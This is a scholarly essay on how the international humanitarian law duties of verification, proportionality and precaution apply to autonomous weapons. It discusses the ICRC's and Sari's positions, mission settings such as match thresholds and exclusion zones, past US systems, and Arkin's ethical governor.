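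Sari considers the machine's share of verification modest here. The signal that the Harpy recognises also defines the category of target, so a match leaves little to interpret. The weapon also attacks as soon as it has confirmed a match, so it does not have to track the same object for long. A match would prove less if a neutral neighbour owned the same model of radar as the enemy, because both radars would emit the same signal. Only the boundary of the search area would then protect the neutral radar, and people would have done part of the individuation beforehand by choosing an area with no neutral radars in it.

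The SPICE-250 is a guided munition made by Rafael, with an electro-optical seeker and target-recognition software. In its standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a specific target to each weapon. Because a person selects the target, the munition is not an autonomous weapon system in this use. Rafael has said that users' own policy and rules of engagement determine whether the munition may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company has also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition.

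Sari therefore builds a more demanding hypothetical case on the same technology. The weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen object until impact. Sari is extrapolating from a real weapon, so the case does not describe how any air force uses it.

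The machine does more of the verification in this example, and it relies on learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the legal category. A tracked chassis and a long barrel usually indicate a self-propelled gun, but an old gun outside a museum has them too. The weapon must also track the same object from detection to impact, even if a vehicle drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out on the other side. If the software adjusted its own target profiles during the mission, it would be changing what counts as a target, which is close to making a new legal characterisation. Rafael says the learning takes place before the strike, so this last problem may not arise with the SPICE-250.

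The table follows Sari's analysis.

| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's extended example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signature library. The machine detects emissions in the area. | People construct the target profiles. The machine searches the area and detects candidates. |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence. The machine tests each signal against it. | People set the required confidence. The machine tests visual features that stand in for the legal category. |
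| Characterising the target in law | People complete this before launch. | People complete this before launch, unless the software later changes the profiles. |
| Individuation | The machine chooses the emitter. | The machine chooses and ranks objects, then tracks them until impact. |

### The ICRC's case for judging every possible strike at activation

The ICRC holds that an attack starts when the weapon is activated, because it wants people to make the legal determinations, and they can do so only before the weapon begins selecting targets by itself. It points out that the 1996 amended protocol on mines already applies several rules that normally govern attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. According to Sari, other lawyers hold that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. On their view, the duties that apply to an attack might first arise when nobody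 is watching. The ICRC's date avoids this because a person is always present at activation.

Users must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, and an unlawful one can rule out activation. Suppose three launchers are hidden in the hills and a truck-mounted crane is parked at a quarry. If the crane could match the target profile, one of the possible strikes is unlawful, and the users may not activate the weapon until they exclude the quarry or improve the profile.

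This way of judging an attack works much better for some targets than for others. The ICRC considers people the hardest case. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce almost the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. Users cannot foresee all such changes of status when they activate a weapon, and the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Objects that are military only because of their current use are also difficult to judge before activation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian service before the strike, but looks the same to a sensor throughout. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their legal status changes less, and they are usually easier to tell from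 civilian objects. According to the ICRC's position paper, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile for an enemy submarine, but the trucks of fleeing civilians could easily match a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It would also limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements, confine use to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and require effective supervision as far as feasible. In August 2026 it urged states to put the "military by nature" restriction back into the draft UN text.

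Even this restriction leaves some uncertainty. A launcher is military by nature, but if friendly troops capture it at 11:00, it will still match the profile at 11:40, when destroying it would bring no military advantage.

### Sari's objections and how far the ICRC can answer them

Sari objects that verification cannot be divided into technical tasks for machines and legal determinations for people, as the ICRC proposes. When a machine matches sensor data against a profile to a required level of confidence, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which Article 57 requires of the attacker. In his view, these activities mix factual and legal questions.

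The ICRC has a reasonable answer, because it also holds that people must decide whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. On this view, a match is an instrument reading, and the user makes the legal judgement earlier, when deciding to rely on that instrument in these conditions. Commanders make similar decisions about guided bombs when they consider whether smoke will block the laser or a false signal will mislead the satellite guidance. But this answer works only if the user knows how the instrument performs where it will be used.

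Sari's main objection is that the ICRC overlooks individuation, the step of identifying the particular object to attack, which has to wait until the weapon has found one. The best reply is that a justified judgement about everything that could trigger a strike also covers the one object that does. If the users have good grounds to believe that only enemy launchers in these hills can match the profile, they do not need to know which launcher the weapon will find.

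This reply is only as strong as the users' knowledge of what is in the area. It is fairly convincing for a weapon that recognises warships in a closed stretch of sea, where the users may know every vessel, but much less so for a two-hour search over farmland, where a vehicle that nobody considered may arrive. The ICRC's legal argument therefore depends on its strict limits. Without them, the users would be guessing about most of the objects their judgement is supposed to cover.

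Sari also sees a tension between the ICRC's position and other statements in the same paper. The ICRC rejects most advance classification of objects as military because attackers have to keep checking a target's status. It says attackers must collect information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. But if the attack begins at activation, something has to collect and evaluate information during the flight. Sari concludes that a weapon that selects its own targets must do this itself.

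The ICRC's position partly answers Sari's objection. It allows some advance classification of objects that are military by nature, and it wants a person to monitor the situation and be able to deactivate the weapon. That person could get information from another drone or from troops nearby. Neither the classification nor the monitoring helps much once the munition is out of contact. For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or disables them. This would limit how long a mistake could continue, but it would not check whether the next object is still a lawful target, so I think Sari's objection succeeds for these weapons.

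He argues that if people must make every legal determination before activation, and individuation can only happen later, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two legal scholars he cites, accept that conclusion because they think automated systems cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. The ICRC rejects it, since it proposes to ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people. The two sides really differ over whether a judgement about a closed set counts as verifying each member. If it does, the ICRC can avoid the conclusion.

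Sari instead proposes letting machines perform verification tasks while people remain bound by the duty. He argues that Article 57 specifies who must comply but does not restrict their methods. He would allow a machine to perform all four components, provided that it can verify targets above the required threshold and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. If people could feasibly verify targets with greater confidence, they would still have to do so, other things being equal.

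The treaty's silence supports this somewhat, though the drafters had little reason in the 1970s to prohibit something they did not expect. Sari also cites the French text, which uses "ceux qui" ("those who") for whoever plans or decides upon an attack, a phrase not confined to natural persons. This argument seems weak, because a phrase wide enough to include a state need not include a munition. States have also not settled whether the "assessment of legal obligations by a human" in their UN draft would permit such delegation.

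The two positions lead to much the same result for a Harpy searching an empty desert for enemy radars. They differ if recognition software improves and a commander wants to send a munition over a town. Better software would not be enough under the ICRC's approach, because people still could not foresee every possible strike, but it might be enough under Sari's if the weapon could meet the legal standard for each object it found.

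### Can anyone weigh civilian harm in advance?

A commander who is certain that every possible target is a launcher still has to consider proportionality. Verification concerns the object's status, but the expected civilian harm depends on where the object is and who is nearby. The military advantage can vary as much, because one launcher may be about to fire on a city while another has run out of rockets.

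Sari therefore concludes that users cannot complete this assessment before the weapon has chosen a target. His stronger claim, that the proportionality rule does not apply until then, is harder to accept. The rule depends on what the attacker expects, and a commander can have expectations about a group of possible strikes. If a weapon was likely to find its targets in a crowded market, the commander could foresee heavy civilian losses without knowing which truck it would choose.

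The ICRC wants the user to judge all the possible strikes together. A cautious way to do this is to compare the greatest civilian harm any strike could foreseeably cause with the smallest advantage any strike could bring. If that combination would be acceptable, so would each individual strike. Suppose a farmhouse in the hills shelters six people and some of the launchers may be empty. Killing six people to destroy an empty launcher would plainly be excessive, so the commander should not activate the munition under those conditions.

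The planners could then exclude all ground within 400 metres of a house and wait for evidence that the launchers are armed. The worst combination might now be one herder near a working launcher, which the commander could find acceptable. This test is stricter than the law requires, because the empty launcher may never go near the farmhouse. But a more lenient test is difficult to justify when no one will look at each target.

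When a munition can strike several times, the commander must also decide which strikes' advantages to count together. The ICRC gives the example of a group of loitering weapons attacking radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The commander may assess the value of each strike as part of that whole attack, because destroying one radar can help to open a route for aircraft. The whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are unrelated, each must be justified by its own advantage, so a commander cannot use the value of an entire campaign to justify civilian deaths beside one isolated radar.

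Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), describe another method, in which a person would decide how much expected civilian harm could be justified by destroying a certain type of target, and the weapon would not attack if its own estimate exceeded that limit. They suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. A commander who thought that no civilian death was justified that day would not use a weapon with this fixed limit.

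Operators could also adjust the limit before launch, or remotely as the situation changed. Schmitt and Thurnher expected that later systems might adjust it themselves, for example by accepting more harm when they found a concentration of tanks or a tank heading for the front. They thought software could estimate civilian harm because existing estimates used objective data and algorithms. They did not expect machines to assess military advantage robustly any time soon, and they left the proportionality decision to people.

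Such a limit has two weaknesses. First, it controls the harm from each strike but not from the whole mission, so a munition with four strikes and a limit of one civilian death per strike could kill four civilians without exceeding it. The first two strikes might have decided the battle and reduced the value of the others. Second, the limit does not require the weapon to minimise harm that falls below it. A weapon that followed only this rule would fire while a cyclist was passing, even if waiting thirty seconds would spare him, yet Article 57 requires feasible precautions even when the harm would be proportionate.

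In a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, Human Rights Watch argued that assessing proportionality involves more than balancing quantities and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement required. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that people also face events they did not foresee. This is fair as far as it goes, especially since under their scheme a person makes the value judgement and the weapon only applies it.

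In a 2020 book cited by Sari, Daniele Amoroso accepts a proportionality calculation fixed at the planning stage only for weapons that cannot loiter and that fly deliberate missions. Planners who send such a weapon against a known depot at 03:00 know roughly what will be there when it arrives, but they don't know this for a munition that circles for two hours. Appealing to reasonableness does not solve this problem, because a reasonable pilot who saw children beside the launcher at 11:40 would use that information, not the estimate from 10:00.

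How long a weapon loiters is only a rough guide to how much can change. Less may change in two hours over a closed military training area than in ten minutes over a suburb. An advance judgement can be adequate if the possible harm and the possible advantage each fall within a narrow range and the users have evidence for those ranges. I doubt that many places where people live would meet these conditions.

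There is more agreement about what to do when a better weapon is available. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if another readily available system could achieve the same objective with less civilian harm. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. A headquarters with an available drone crew therefore cannot defend a rough advance estimate on the grounds that the munition could not observe the target area.

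### What the weapon could do with an unfinished judgement

If some judgements remain open at activation, Sari sees three design options. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the judgement itself, or disengage when a judgement exceeds its competence.

Returning the decision to a person gives the best chance of a real assessment. The munition finds a launcher, sends an image to the operator and waits. The operator can then see the actual object and the families beside it. This requires a working data link and sensors that produce something a person can interpret. An operator could not learn from a Harpy's record of a radar signal who was standing near the antenna. It also takes time. The Lieber Institute article calls this option operationally self-defeating, which seems too strong as a general claim. It may be true of a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile, but if a launcher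 will stay in place for fifteen minutes, the operator can take a minute to look at it. A less obvious drawback is that the user gives up some of the autonomy they wanted, because an operator who approves each specific target is again selecting the targets.

A weapon that makes the judgement itself can act quickly and without a communications link. The drawbacks depend on the judgement. Recognising a known radar signal is a narrow task that engineers can test, but deciding whether destroying a launcher justifies killing a herder is not. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems are not sophisticated enough to judge proportionality. He would allow users to delegate a verification task only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and explain afterwards how it did so. This requirement is sensible but demanding, because testers would have to examine the weapon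 in many of the situations it could meet. If they miss a fault, every munition with the same software may repeat it.

If the munition breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, nobody has to make the hardest judgement, which is weighing that risk against the military advantage. However, it will break off very often, since a barn, a parked car or an orchard could be enough to stop an attack. An enemy who learned this could protect its launchers by placing them near such property.

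Sari says this option demands the least of the technology, but the demands are still considerable. The munition must detect when a situation exceeds its capabilities, and a camera cannot see a family asleep under a roof. If the munition does not detect them, it will not disengage. The ICRC holds that technical safeguards do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, so the users would still have to judge the area before activation.

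One munition could combine these designs. It might identify launchers itself, break off if it detected anything civilian within 200 metres, and refer doubtful matches to the operator. The designers would then have to decide what it does if the link fails while the operator is considering a match. Breaking off is the only defensible default, even though the commander may lose the chance to destroy a launcher, because otherwise the munition would attack when neither the users' advance judgement nor its own sensors had resolved the doubt.

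## Turning an approved judgement into mission settings

A commander approves an attack in words. For example, a hypothetical order might be to attack the enemy's truck-mounted rocket launchers in the northern hills between 10:00 and 12:00, keep strikes away from inhabited houses, and stop if friendly troops move in. The operator has to replace each phrase with something that software can compare with readings from the weapon's sensors, clock and navigation system, such as a stored description, a boundary on a map or a maximum count. The operator can enter the times as written, but the weapon has no setting for whether a house is inhabited, so the staff will probably set a minimum distance from every house on the map.

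Operators can use only the settings that the designers provided. If the munition cannot store excluded places, operators cannot enter the lawyer's condition about houses on the morning of the mission. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that developers must therefore build in the legal requirements from the beginning, and that commanders should bring lawyers and engineers together while the military is still deciding what it wants the weapon to do.

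The authority to choose the settings comes from higher command. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, write that rules of engagement can restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, geographic range, time on station and use of munitions. A senior headquarters can therefore set outer limits for a whole campaign, and the mission commander can choose tighter ones for each mission.

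Settings are also only one way of controlling such a weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm institute and the ICRC, also describes control over the surroundings, such as a roadblock that keeps civilian traffic out, and supervision by people who can intervene. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) doubt in that study that settings alone would be enough to comply with the law in most combat, because settings cannot replace judgements about context.

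### Proxy features

A target profile describes physical properties that sensors can detect, but none of these properties makes an object a lawful target. They are proxies that usually accompany a lawful target but can also occur without one.

*Target profiles* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, uses landmines to illustrate the problem. The treaties define an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A typical one has a spring that reacts to any weight above roughly 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a six-year-old or a goat can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that reacts only above 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a farmer's tractor still fits it.

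The objects that fit a profile therefore only partly overlap with the objects the commander wants to attack. A crude profile covers too many objects, so its users need stricter control over where they send the weapon. A very narrow profile can miss real targets, such as a launcher under a tarpaulin. In another example from Article 36, the commander wants to hit armoured vehicles, but the weapon reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine. Civilian cars also fit that profile, and a commander who does not know this cannot estimate the harm.

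A proxy works best when the sensor measures the same property that makes the object military. An incoming missile is dangerous because it is flying fast towards the ship, and the ship's gun radar measures its speed and direction. A launcher's tubes exist to fire rockets, so their shape is also a fairly good proxy.

Sensors have much less to detect when an object is military only because of its use. Cherry and Johnson wrote in 2020 that autonomous weapons could not yet distinguish a civilian truck from the same truck in military use. Better image recognition will help only where the difference is visible, and the difference may be hidden under a tarpaulin or lie in the driver's orders. Boulanin and colleagues argue that users cannot assume that a bridge, for example, remains a military objective throughout the weapon's flight unless someone controls the surroundings in real time.

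Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can depend on whether they have surrendered or are injured, which no sensor measures directly. Engineers could program a weapon not to fire when its camera detects a white flag, but this rule would cover only one way of surrendering and would not protect someone who is unconscious. Boulanin and colleagues add that such a weapon would take away its user's freedom to show mercy where the law does not require it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, but argues that this would not resolve the other concerns about these weapons.

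### Target profile and match threshold

The target profile encodes the judgement that objects of a certain type are military objectives. Engineers and intelligence staff build it, often years before the mission, and the commander chooses among the target types that the rules of engagement allow. In the US government's view, a commander can comply with the principle of distinction without a particular target in mind. According to its working paper for the UN talks, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the commander must intend to attack potential military objectives, and the weapon must select and engage them reliably enough.

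The profile does not include the object's present condition. A launcher wrecked by another strike an hour earlier may still have the shape the profile describes. Hitting it again would bring no military advantage and could injure people who have come to look at the wreck.

The match threshold determines how closely an object must resemble the target profile before the weapon may attack. The software gives each object a score, and the weapon treats anything above the threshold as a match. Setting the threshold therefore means judging how certain the attacker must be about the target. Engineers may set it during development, because they have the test data. But the choice has legal consequences, so the commander should at least approve it and know what errors to expect.

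The threshold does not account for how common launchers and similar-looking vehicles are in the area, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the object has a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher. In a valley with many lorries and no launchers, every match is wrong, however high its score.

### One threshold in a quiet area and a busy one

The following mission is invented, and so are its numbers. A munition searches an area that contains 10 enemy launchers and 500 civilian trucks. At its current threshold, it matches 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly matches 1 per cent of trucks. On average it will produce:

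- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct matches
- 500 × 0.01 = 5 wrong matches

That makes 14.5 matches in total, of which 5, or about 34 per cent, are wrong. If the same area held only 50 trucks, the munition would wrongly match 0.5 trucks on average, and 0.5 out of 10 matches, or 5 per cent, would be wrong.

Now suppose that the engineers tested the software on 100 launchers and 100 trucks. It would have matched 95 launchers and one truck, so about 1 per cent of its matches would have been wrong. A legal adviser who saw only this result could easily expect the munition to be right 99 times out of 100 in the area with 500 trucks, where the same software would be wrong far more often.

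The last row of the table shows a stricter threshold, again with invented values. It matches only 70 per cent of launchers but reduces wrong matches to 0.1 per cent of trucks.

| Situation | Launchers matched | Trucks matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 100 launchers and 100 trucks | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 launchers and 50 trucks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10 launchers and 500 trucks | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
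| 10 launchers and 500 trucks, stricter threshold | 7 | 0.5 | 7% |

The stricter threshold spares four or five trucks on average, but the munition now misses three launchers instead of at most one. Those launchers may then fire at friendly troops or a city. Sending a second munition might not help, because the same software would probably miss the same three. Even with the stricter threshold, the share of wrong matches is higher than in the quiet area.

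A commander could also work backwards from the share of wrong matches that seems acceptable. If the limit were one in ten, the original threshold would be good enough for an area with up to about 105 trucks. The approval could include that number and would lapse if a drone counted 300. The commander cannot use arithmetic to decide whether one in ten is acceptable. The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful is much stricter, and even the area with 50 trucks would fail it unless the users found a way to exclude the trucks.

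The 1 per cent error rate is an average over the trucks in the test, and a real mission may differ. Most of the errors may come from one model, such as the truck-mounted crane. An area with a quarry might contain many of those cranes, which would push the error rate well above 1 per cent. The figure could also apply either to each truck or to each scan of a truck. If the munition scans every truck ten times and each scan carries an independent 1 per cent risk, almost 10 per cent of the trucks will match at least once, which is about 48 trucks instead of 5. The errors would probably not be fully independent, since a truck that does not look like a launcher on the first scan is unlikely to look like one on the second. A reviewer should still ask the engineers whether their figure is per truck or per scan.

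The United States lists several factors that determine whether someone may rely on a machine's assessment of a target, including how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports the assessment, and how urgent the decision is. If the error rate is significant, other evidence contradicts the machine and there is no hurry, the operator should look for more information before striking. These factors were written for machines that advise a person. Users of an autonomous weapon have to consider them before activation, because afterwards there may be nobody to look for more information. They also need to define "error rate", since the same munition in the same area has a rate of 1 per cent or 34 per cent depending on the definition.

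### Area, duration and number of engagements

The area setting limits attacks to surroundings in which they have been judged acceptable. The commander and planners draw the boundary, within any limits in the rules of engagement. The United States also envisages cases in which the area itself is a military objective and the weapon is used to keep enemy forces out of it. This would apply to few places and would not settle who else the weapon might hit there.

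The commander also needs control over the surroundings, because a boundary that keeps the munition in does not keep trucks out. Boulanin and colleagues mention exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, and physical barriers with warning signs on land. They also point out that fences and signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, which is partly why many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A two-hour closure with soldiers at each road into the hills would probably work better than a sign that has to last for years.

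The duration setting is based on a judgement that the facts will stay true until time runs out. The commander sets it, ideally after asking the intelligence staff how quickly the area changes. Fuel or battery life limits how long the munition can search, but is unrelated to how long the intelligence stays valid. The setting also doesn't account for changes during the search. If a school bus breaks down in the search area at 10:05, the munition can keep searching for the remaining 115 minutes.

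Duration also affects the number of wrong matches. Suppose the 500 trucks drive through the area at a rate of 250 an hour instead of being parked there. A twelve-minute mission would then encounter about 50 of them, which reduces the expected number of wrong matches to 0.5. But the munition would also have much less time to find launchers, so the share of matches that are wrong might not fall nearly as much.

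The commander sets the number of engagements, up to the number of warheads on board. This setting reflects the judgement that the combined effects of all the strikes would be acceptable. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver, because otherwise they could not assess its effects.

This limit reduces the total harm but does not improve accuracy. If the weapon may strike four times in the area with 500 trucks, and it finds launchers and trucks in random order, it will hit 1.4 trucks on average. If it may strike only once, it still has about one chance in three of hitting a truck. The limit may also apply to each munition separately, so a unit that launches five munitions with one strike each has authorised five strikes, even if the commander had only one strike in mind.

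### Excluded places and distances

In the mission settings, staff can list places that the weapon must not attack. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. Schools and hospitals are marked because they have legal protection, and the other areas because strikes near people are judged too harmful. Targeting staff can copy the protected objects from the no-strike list. Collateral damage analysts can propose a distance around houses based on the warhead, which the commander approves.

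The distance is a poor substitute for the judgement about harm, because it stays the same whether the house is empty or thirty people are sheltering in it. A circle with a 400-metre radius covers about half a square kilometre, so 30 isolated farmhouses would remove some 15 square kilometres from a search area of 40. A commander who thinks this is too much will want a shorter distance. That may be justified if the unit switches to a smaller warhead, but not if the only reason is that the launchers are close to the farms.

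An exclusion zone on a map also protects only things that stay where they are. It can cover a hospital but not the hospital's ambulances, or families walking along a road. It also does not protect the driver of a truck 500 metres from the nearest house if the weapon mistakes the truck for a launcher, because the analysts calculated the distance to protect people near a launcher, not anyone inside it.

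### Aborting and losing contact

Abort conditions implement the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Engineers decide which events the weapon can detect, and the commander chooses among them. Boulanin and colleagues describe mechanisms that might make a weapon stop, return to a set place or destroy itself when it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area or time. The legal duty is much broader, because it applies whenever it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, whatever the reason. Designers must specify each abort condition in advance, so the conditions omit any reason the designers did not foresee or the sensors cannot detect.

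A supervisor can cover some of those cases, but this takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

*people = vehicles + payloads + 1*

The extra person is a safety officer. Under the formula, four munitions with one payload each would require nine people. The formula is a rule of thumb, not a legal standard, but a plan in which one operator watches four screens should at least raise questions. An order to abort can also take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to reach the weapon, and a few seconds may be too long once the munition has started to dive.

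The last setting determines what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It depends on whether the attack would be lawful without supervision, which the commander has to judge before launch. An approval that relied on an operator watching the roads no longer holds once contact is lost. If the commander approved the attack without counting on supervision, the other settings might justify letting it continue.

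Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for an enemy jamming the link, and to rely more heavily on other restrictions where jamming is possible. A commander who expects jamming should therefore choose the area, duration and threshold as if nobody will be able to supervise the weapon. A self-destruct setting for lost connections also needs thought, because the wreckage, and perhaps an exploding warhead, will fall to the ground. The setting does not account for where the weapon is at that moment unless the designers have linked it to the map.

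The table brings the settings together.

| Legal judgement | Setting | Who sets it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of this type are military objectives. | Target profile | Engineers build it and the commander selects it. | The object's present use and condition |
| The attacker is certain enough about the target. | Match threshold | Engineers propose it and the commander should approve it. | The number of similar-looking civilian objects in the area |
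| An attack is acceptable in these surroundings. | Area | The commander, within the rules of engagement | People and vehicles that enter later |
| The facts will stay true for long enough. | Duration | The commander, with advice from intelligence staff | Changes before time runs out |
| The combined effects of the strikes are acceptable. | Number of engagements | The commander | Whether each strike hits the right object |
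| Certain objects have legal protection. | Excluded places | Targeting staff, from the no-strike list | Unlisted places and anything that moves |
| The attack will not cause disproportionate harm. | Exclusion distance | Analysts propose it and the commander approves it. | How many people are inside the house, and what the strike is worth |
| The attack will stop if it becomes unlawful. | Abort conditions | Engineers provide them and the commander chooses. | Events that no sensor or supervisor notices |
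| The attack is lawful without supervision. | Behaviour after losing contact | The commander, before launch | Later changes, and where the weapon is when the link fails |

Each of these settings is a physical limit, not a legal rule. People have chosen the limit because they expect the weapon to act lawfully within it. The reasons for the limits therefore need to stay with the mission file. An operator who sees only "400 metres" cannot tell whether the figure came from the size of the warhead or from an assumption that the nearest farm was empty. Some researchers, however, want to write the legal rules in a formal language that a machine can process.

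The settings depend on each other. A crude target profile may be acceptable in a small area that soldiers have closed to traffic, and a long duration may be acceptable far out at sea. Changing one setting can undermine the reasons for another, so an operator who extends the mission by an hour may also need a higher threshold. A reviewer should therefore approve the settings as a set rather than one by one.

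### How armed forces have limited targets and search areas

Armed forces rarely publish the settings of real missions, but official and scholarly sources describe their general practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out, and many cannot move. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that all existing systems let a person restrict where, when and for how long they operate, and which types of target they may attack.

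*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes two main ways the United States has limited its autonomous weapons. Their software compares possible targets with a library of approved types, and the weapon does not attack anything outside the library. The military also restricts the size of the search area and the length of the search. Work is a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense who supports the use of such weapons, so he had some reason to choose examples of restraint. The examples still show how much a weapon's surroundings matter.

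CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could remain active for a long time, yet Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low. The mine listened for a particular kind of acoustic signature and ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. It was therefore unlikely to encounter objects it could mistake for a target, like the trucks in the invented mission.

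The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition then finds an armoured vehicle by itself. Because a person has chosen the group, US policy does not classify the bomb as an autonomous weapon. It normally covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and the submunitions attack within seconds. Work cites the bomb to argue against requiring supervision of every step, which would take 40 operators in this case. His argument is convincing for such a small area and short time, but much less so for a munition that searches for two hours.

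The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s shows how the area a weapon needs to search can grow with time. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the area that the enemy ship could have reached at full speed since launch. After half an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large and may contain many more merchant ships. The US Navy never used the missile in combat and later retired it.

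The closest real counterpart to the munition in the hills is LOCAAS, which the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find ballistic missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times the area the CBU-105 can search. Its tests succeeded, but the Department of Defense never fielded it. Work explains that the department's leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, particularly with a larger area or a longer mission. A data link could have reduced this risk, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. The later US directive on autonomy in weapons also addresses limits on time and area.

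LOCAAS had a library of approved targets, a bounded area and a limited flight time, and officials still did not trust it over land. This suggests that the right kinds of settings are not enough if the area they allow is too large or too busy. More recent practice may be less cautious. In March 2026, the ICRC warned of a trend towards looser constraints on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them.

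## Legal rules written as machine constraints

Mission settings limit where and for how long a weapon may search, but they do not test whether attacking what it finds would be lawful. Since 2007, researchers have proposed several ways to add such a test. Lawyers and engineers would write legal rules, or a commander's orders, in a form that software can process, and the weapon could fire only after a program had applied them. If the munition over the hills recognised a launcher, a separate program would compare the proposed attack with a list of rules before the munition could dive. The list might include a ban on attacking anything close to a clinic.

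### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the best-known early design in 2007. By 2009, he and his colleagues had a working prototype, funded by the US Army Research Office. Arkin called the design an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon's controls, and it blocks any attack that fails its checks.

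The governor takes as input a proposed attack, a list of constraints and a sensor report that gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a level of certainty. Each constraint states whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, which law or order it comes from and whether it is active on this mission. It also includes an explanation for people and a logical expression for the software. For example, one prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in the system permanently, and changing one requires two-key permission. Staff load the rules of engagement separately for each mission.

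The program then works through these steps:

1. It continues only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and military necessity exists.
2. It checks that the robot's certainty about the target is above the threshold for the mission.
3. It blocks the attack if any active prohibition applies.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
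5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

The last step also limits how much collateral damage is acceptable, based on the priority people assigned to the target. The prototype accepted no collateral damage at priority 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical. They still show how easily a table can depart from the law, because the proportionality rule applies however important the target is.

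If every check succeeds, the governor lets the attack proceed with a chosen weapon and release position. Otherwise, it suppresses the attack and reports the constraint responsible.

The team tested the prototype in simulation, on a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's main software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, enemy soldiers attended a funeral inside an approved kill zone. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position that would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack because the convoy's priority permitted a low level of damage.

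Both results depend on people's earlier choices. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, and the programmers turned this into a broader ban on attacking anything near it. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as cultural property and mark it on the map. At a burial ground missing from the map, the same program would have found no landmark to protect. Both scenarios also assume, as Arkin's team acknowledged, that the drone has already identified the enemy correctly, which is the hardest part of the problem.

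Operators could override a constraint by changing the field that marks it as active. In the abstract of the 2007 report, Arkin also recommends a mechanism for identifying operators and advising them of their ultimate responsibility for deploying the system. The abstract is quoted in *robot ethics*, a page of notes by FoAM, an arts and research network. Arkin's group, the Mobile Robot Lab, lists a later paper on giving this advice before a mission. Recording who accepted responsibility gives investigators someone to question, but it cannot make an attack lawful if the operator has switched off a constraint that the law requires. Neither scenario included an override.

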